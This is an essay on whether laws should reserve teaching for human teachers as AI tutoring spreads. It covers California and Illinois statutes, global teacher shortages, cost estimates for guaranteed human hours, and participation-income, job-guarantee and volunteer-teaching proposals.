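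Two American states have reserved some teaching for people. In July 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 2370, which requires the instructor of record at community colleges, public colleges that mostly offer two-year courses, to be a qualified person. An earlier version, the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024), would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool", but that restriction was dropped. FACCC, the faculty association that worked with legislators on the bill, notes that it doesn't cover grading or tutoring.

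Illinois followed on 15 August 2025, when the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859* (2025) became a public act. Under Illinois Statutes' *Use of artificial intelligence in instruction* (2026), each community college board must require course instructors to be individuals with set qualifications. Swanson explains that colleges may use AI to support teaching but not as the only source of instruction. The California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026) would go further by extending the rule to the California State University system and stating explicitly that its faculty members must be people.

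These rules are easy to satisfy without much human teaching. A Californian college could name one lecturer for a course of two thousand students and have software do the explaining and marking. The Illinois wording is stricter, but an hour-long talk at the start of term might be enough to keep software from being the only source of instruction. Both laws apply mainly to adults, for whom the cultural argument is weaker than for six-year-olds.

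Rules written without AI in mind give young children more protection. English nurseries must have at least one member of staff for every three children under two. Most countries require schoolteachers to hold a qualification that only people can get. Some newer rules reserve particular decisions for people. Shaheed reports that the United Kingdom has told exam boards that it is illegal to use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. The European Union's AI Act treats AI in education as high-risk and requires checks before anyone sells it, but it doesn't reserve teaching for people.

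International bodies have mostly favored keeping human teachers. Shaheed's report concludes that AI should "support, not replace" well-trained educators and face-to-face learning. Education leaders endorsed the Santiago Consensus in August 2025, and the Teacher Task Force, an alliance that UNESCO hosts, reads it as affirming that teachers are irreplaceable. The Task Force's own position paper, introduced in *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, is about keeping teachers' professional autonomy. A worldwide rule on human teachers would most likely be part of the 1966 recommendation on the status of teachers, which UNESCO and the International Labour Organization are now revising. Governments could ignore the rule because it would be only a recommendation.

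Unions go further. At the International Labour Conference in June 2026, a leader of Education International argued that technology should complement human capacities. *How to Build Bargaining Power in the Face of Education Digitalisation*, from ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, says no AI system can replace the support and empathy of education professionals. In the United States, the NEA (2024), the largest teachers' union, wants teachers to use AI within "human-centered teaching and learning". Better software could prove the European claim wrong, as it could Selwyn's, so a union that wants a lasting rule would do better to state what children are owed.

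Others are moving towards teaching with AI. Arizona approved a charter school on Alpha's model. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI listed personalised education among the technology's main benefits, and the only education example in its November brief was an AI tutor, according to Education International. None of this is a government plan for schools without adults.

### Whether the laws protect children or a guild

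A sceptic will see these laws as ordinary protection of a trade. The union that represents Cook County's college staff initiated the Illinois bill. The California Assembly passed AB 2370 unanimously, but *California Bars AI From Replacing College Instructors* points out that nobody seems to have proposed replacing the instructors. A unanimous vote for a ban that costs nothing shows little about how many legislators would keep it if a machine course cost a tenth as much and its students did better.

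A rule that suits teachers can also suit children, just as laws against quack medicine benefited both doctors and patients, so the motive for a rule doesn't settle whether it is good. A better test is whether the rule protects what makes a human teacher worth having. The American laws do this badly because they require credentials in a subject, which is exactly where the machine will be ahead. Swanson's best reasons are instead that faculty members answer for their judgments, belong to a discipline, and are often the first to notice that a student has stopped coming and to ask whether she is all right. A retired nurse without a teaching qualification could do all of this, but the law would bar her from teaching.

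A law also can't restore the authority that Arendt thought teachers drew from knowing more, once the software on pupils' phones can answer more questions than their teachers can. Changing the teacher's role would work better. A football coach usually plays worse than the team's best striker, but the players still listen because he watches them and cares about the result. A history teacher could keep the same kind of authority if she sent her class to the machine for the facts, then made them defend a judgment in front of one another. Keeping it would be much harder if she gave lectures that the machine gives better.

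### Places with no teacher to protect

The world has about 107 million teachers and needs 50 million more by 2030 to offer every child a place from pre-school to secondary school. Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026) divides the additional 50 million into 44 million for primary and secondary schools and 6 million for pre-schools. The need is greatest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 15 million, and southern Asia, at 7.8 million, according to Education International's *Education leaders call for urgent action to address global crisis* (2025). Europe and North America are nearly 5 million short.

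A worldwide ban on teaching by machines would leave a village that has no mathematics teacher with no mathematics lessons. This is the strongest objection to reserving teaching for humans by law, and an exemption can meet most of it. The law could forbid a school to use machines in place of a teacher it has or could hire, and allow them in every other school. But a government would then save money by never filling the post. This temptation would be weaker if the exemption lapsed after a few years unless the government showed that it had tried to recruit a teacher.

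In her report, Shaheed doubts that AI is a realistic answer to teacher shortages and warns of job losses in poor countries that already struggle to recruit. But when she presented it, she said that AI offered such countries new opportunities, according to a United Nations summary. Nigerian pupils who used Copilot after school made gains, which supports the more hopeful view, although they had computers and a teacher in the room. Shaheed reports that between a third and well over half of schools in many poor and rural areas lack reliable internet.

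Machines could also let a country's existing teachers give more lessons. 穆灿灿 (2026), in *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*, a China Education Daily report on UNESCO's October 2026 figures, puts the average teacher's week at about 60 hours, of which only 19 are in class. Much of the rest goes on preparation, marking and administration. According to the report, 58% of the 50 million recruits would replace people who leave, so the workforce needs to grow by about 21 million, or a fifth. If software freed each current teacher to spend just under four more hours a week in class, they could give as many extra lessons as 21 million additional teachers would.

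That sum assumes teachers are interchangeable, though a teacher in Lisbon can't take a class in Chad. Countries would still have to replace the 29 million who leave. But it shows that machines could ease a shortage without taking over lessons, and that a marking tool might put more human teachers in front of children than a ban would.

Money would also help. UNESCO estimates that salaries for the new primary and secondary posts will cost about $120 billion a year by 2030. If that covers only added posts, not replacements for teachers who leave, it comes to roughly $6,500 a year per teacher. A rich country that thinks children need human teachers could pay for many of them abroad with what a small improvement at home would cost.

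### A guaranteed minimum of human hours

A state could let machines teach and promise every child a certain number of hours with an adult. American universities already follow a similar rule. To count as distance education for federal student aid, an online course must have "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. Otherwise it counts as a correspondence course, and a college that offers too many of those loses the aid.

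That rule has a discouraging history. In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general found that Western Governors University, a large online institution, offered too little of the interaction the rule requires and recommended that it repay $713 million. In 2019 the department declined to collect the money, partly because the rule had been unclear. Officials can easily count hours, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone was paying attention to the student.

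The cost is easier to work out for America's 54 million pupils and 3.6 million teachers. Public school teachers earned about $72,000 on average in 2023–24, or $108,000 if pensions, health insurance and payroll taxes add 50%. Classroom assistants earn about $35,000, or $52,500 on the same assumption. Suppose an assistant can watch over twice as many pupils as a teacher can teach, and an hour of machine tutoring costs seven cents a pupil. The figures below leave out buildings, buses and schools' current support staff.

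| Six-hour school day | Teachers | Extra assistants | Cost a year | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers all day, as now | 3.6 million | 0 | $389 billion | $7,200 |
| Two hours with a teacher, four with a machine | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | $195 billion | $3,600 |
| The same, with classes a third of the size | 3.6 million | 1.2 million | $455 billion | $8,400 |
| Machines all day | 0 | 1.8 million | $99 billion | $1,800 |

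Guaranteeing every child two hours a day with a teacher, instead of none, would cost about $97 billion a year, or $1,800 a pupil. That is less than a quarter of what the country spends on teachers now. A school with no teachers would still have to pay adults to keep the children safe, and that would be most of its cost, so a school board that switched to seven-cent lessons would save much less than it expected.

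The third row is the most interesting. For about $66 billion more than it spends today, the United States could keep every teacher and have each of them work with eight children at a time instead of 24. In those two hours, a teacher could hear every pupil argue a point, and would probably know which of them had stopped eating lunch. By the same calculation, a fair voucher would be $3,600 a child, enough for a poor family to pay for a place at a mixed school, since $1,800 would cover only a machine school.

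The cost depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that six-year-olds need fewer adults with the machine than without it. If they needed as many, the assistants would cost twice as much. The second is that salaries stay at $72,000, and they might not. Korinek and Juelfs show that generous payments to everyone raise wages, because people who don't need a job can turn down a bad one. In an economy without material need, a pleasant school might find volunteers, while a school with difficult pupils would have to pay more than now or improve the work.

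### Paying people to contribute

A state could pay people for many kinds of useful activity, rather than protecting a particular job, and some could choose to teach or care for children. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996. It would go to everyone who took part in society, which included having a job, studying, caring for children or elderly relatives, and doing approved voluntary work. Such a scheme would pay a father for teaching his daughter to read, which a law reserving classrooms for qualified teachers would not do.

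Susskind's conditional basic income is a similar proposal for a world without enough paid work for everyone. People without jobs would have to do something for their community in return for the money. He thinks a society in which a few people's taxes support everyone else will hold together only if recipients visibly give something back, and he counts teaching and caring among the ways to do it.

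The political scientists Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that the weak point of Atkinson's scheme is that somebody has to check whether people are contributing. A grandmother who tells stories to three children every afternoon is surely contributing, but she would need an inspector to visit or her daughter to sign a form to prove it. Officials could accept every claim, which would make the scheme a basic income with paperwork, or investigate, which would be expensive and intrude on families.

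If people in the imagined country live on the payment and lose it when they stop contributing, they have to work to live, so material need remains. The country can pay people for contributing and still be free of material need only if everyone unconditionally receives enough to live on and the payment comes on top. The payment would then be a small wage, with the advantage of reaching people no employer would hire.

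A job guarantee is simpler to run, since the state offers a job to anyone who wants one. The best recent trial took place in Marienthal, the Austrian village whose mill closed. From 2020 the regional employment service offered a paid job to every resident unemployed for a year or more. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, more structured days, more contact with others and a stronger sense of being useful, but no better physical health. There were only about sixty participants, and most people in Austria had jobs, so some of the gain may have been relief at being normal again.

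Schools would be an obvious but risky place to create such jobs. A job guarantee exists for the worker's sake, and someone who needs company and a timetable may be wonderful with five-year-olds or bored by them. A state that has promised everyone a job will find it awkward to reject people who are unsuited to the work. It would be safer to decide first what children need from adults, and then offer those posts to people who want them, including people employers have no use for.

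### What a planner would pay for

Korinek and Juelfs reach the opposite conclusion from Atkinson and Susskind. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing and can assign both work and income. As machines produce more, the planner phases out work, starting with the people who are least productive and enjoy their jobs least. Those people lose little by stopping, and an hour of leisure is worth as much to them as to anyone. Everyone gets the same income, but the most productive people keep working longest, so they end up worse off than the rest.

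The planner lets a person keep working, even when what she produces is worth nothing, if her first hour of work gives her more satisfaction than the hour of leisure it replaces. Devoted teachers therefore stay, and unhappy ones are among the first to stop working. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of the world's employees are not engaged in their work, so they expect most people to be glad to leave.

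The model is incomplete for teaching because it includes the worker's time but not the pupil's. A gardener who grows worthless beans harms no one, but a teacher whose lessons are worse than the machine's takes up an hour of thirty children's time, so her output can be negative however much she enjoys the work.

The planner pays people to work more than they would choose in only two cases. One is that their work benefits others who don't pay for it, which economists call a positive externality. The other is that they underrate what work does for them, as a lonely man might who stays in bed but would be happier with a reason to get up. Korinek and Juelfs call this an internality. The right subsidy is

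s = [ᾱ x̄′(ā) + α x′(a) − α̂ x′(â)] / u′(c)

The first term in the brackets is what a little more of this person's work adds to everyone else's wellbeing. The other two terms are what it actually adds to her own wellbeing, minus what she thinks it adds. Dividing by u′(c), the value to her of one more unit of goods, converts the total into money. If nobody else gains and she judges her own interest correctly, the subsidy is zero.

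Suppose that an hour of someone's teaching brings others 2 units of satisfaction. If an extra dollar is worth 0.1 units to her, the subsidy should be $20 an hour. In a country so rich that an extra dollar is worth only 0.02 units to her, it should be $100. Korinek and Juelfs don't point this out, but the case for paying her gets stronger as machine-made goods become plentiful, provided that her work does benefit others.

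Passing on a culture looks like this kind of benefit. When a child in Cardiff learns Welsh, every other Welsh speaker gains someone to talk to, and none of them pays for her lessons. Parents who think only of their own family will therefore buy too few lessons. The benefit to others is largest when a language has few speakers, because one more speaker matters far more to a group of 999 than to all the speakers of English. So the argument supports generous payments for small languages and local traditions, but hardly any for teaching that would happen everywhere anyway.

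But the other speakers gain from her knowing Welsh, whoever taught her. If a machine can teach it as well as a person, the subsidy should go to whatever brings the most children into the language, which might be the machine. Human teaching merits a separate payment only for what it alone provides. For example, Dewey held that adults work out what they think by explaining it, and a child needs living people to speak the language with. That need for people to speak with would justify paying for Welsh-speaking football clubs and kitchens at least as much as for arithmetic lessons in Welsh.

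People also disagree about which traditions are benefits. An atheist might regard a neighbour's religious teaching as a harm, and Bourdieu and Passeron thought that schools that pass on a culture also pass on its owners' advantages. Korinek and Juelfs worry that letting some people impose their idea of useful work on others is illiberal, and they expect societies to find better ways than work to provide most of these benefits. A state could avoid choosing between cultures by giving every child the same budget for human teaching and letting families decide how to spend it. This would protect small traditions, but only those whose members still care about them.

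### Many adults who each teach a little

None of these arrangements requires teaching to be a full-time occupation. In *Deschooling Society* (1971), the priest and critic Ivan Illich proposed exchanges where people could teach whatever skill they had to anyone who wanted to learn it. In his best example, from New York in 1956, the Catholic archdiocese wanted several hundred clergy, teachers and social workers to learn Spanish quickly. A colleague of his advertised on the radio for native speakers and hired a few dozen, mostly teenagers who had dropped out of school. They learned in a week to use a language manual and, by Illich's account, finished the job within six months. The learners were motivated adults, and the teenagers were teaching their own language.

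A national version needn't be a heavy burden. Giving 54 million American pupils two hours a day in groups of five would take about 3.9 billion adult hours a year. Shared among 200 million people of working age, that is about 19 hours a year each, or half a working week. At average American wages the time is worth something like $140 billion, but in a country where nobody needs to earn, people would give up only whatever else they would have done with it.

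If everyone did an equal share, however, a child would have about nineteen adults in a year, each for nineteen hours, and few would learn much about her. If one adult in ten served instead, for about five weeks spread over the year, she would have two adults. The fairest division of the work is the worst for the child, which is a reason to ask for volunteers before making service compulsory. Volunteers would also be less likely to resent her. Schools would still have to vet twenty million people and need some professionals to run things and notice when a volunteer was doing badly.

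Another danger of compulsory service is that whoever organises it also writes the lessons. In 1961 Cuba sent about 100,000 young people, many of them teenagers from the cities, to teach the rural poor to read. By the government's figures, illiteracy fell from about 23% to under 4% in a year. The volunteers lived with the families they taught, and both sides remembered it for the rest of their lives. Their primer also taught the government's politics, with lessons on its land reform, cooperatives and militias. A service that let adults teach what they already knew, as Illich's teenagers did, would pass on much more than one government's view of the country.
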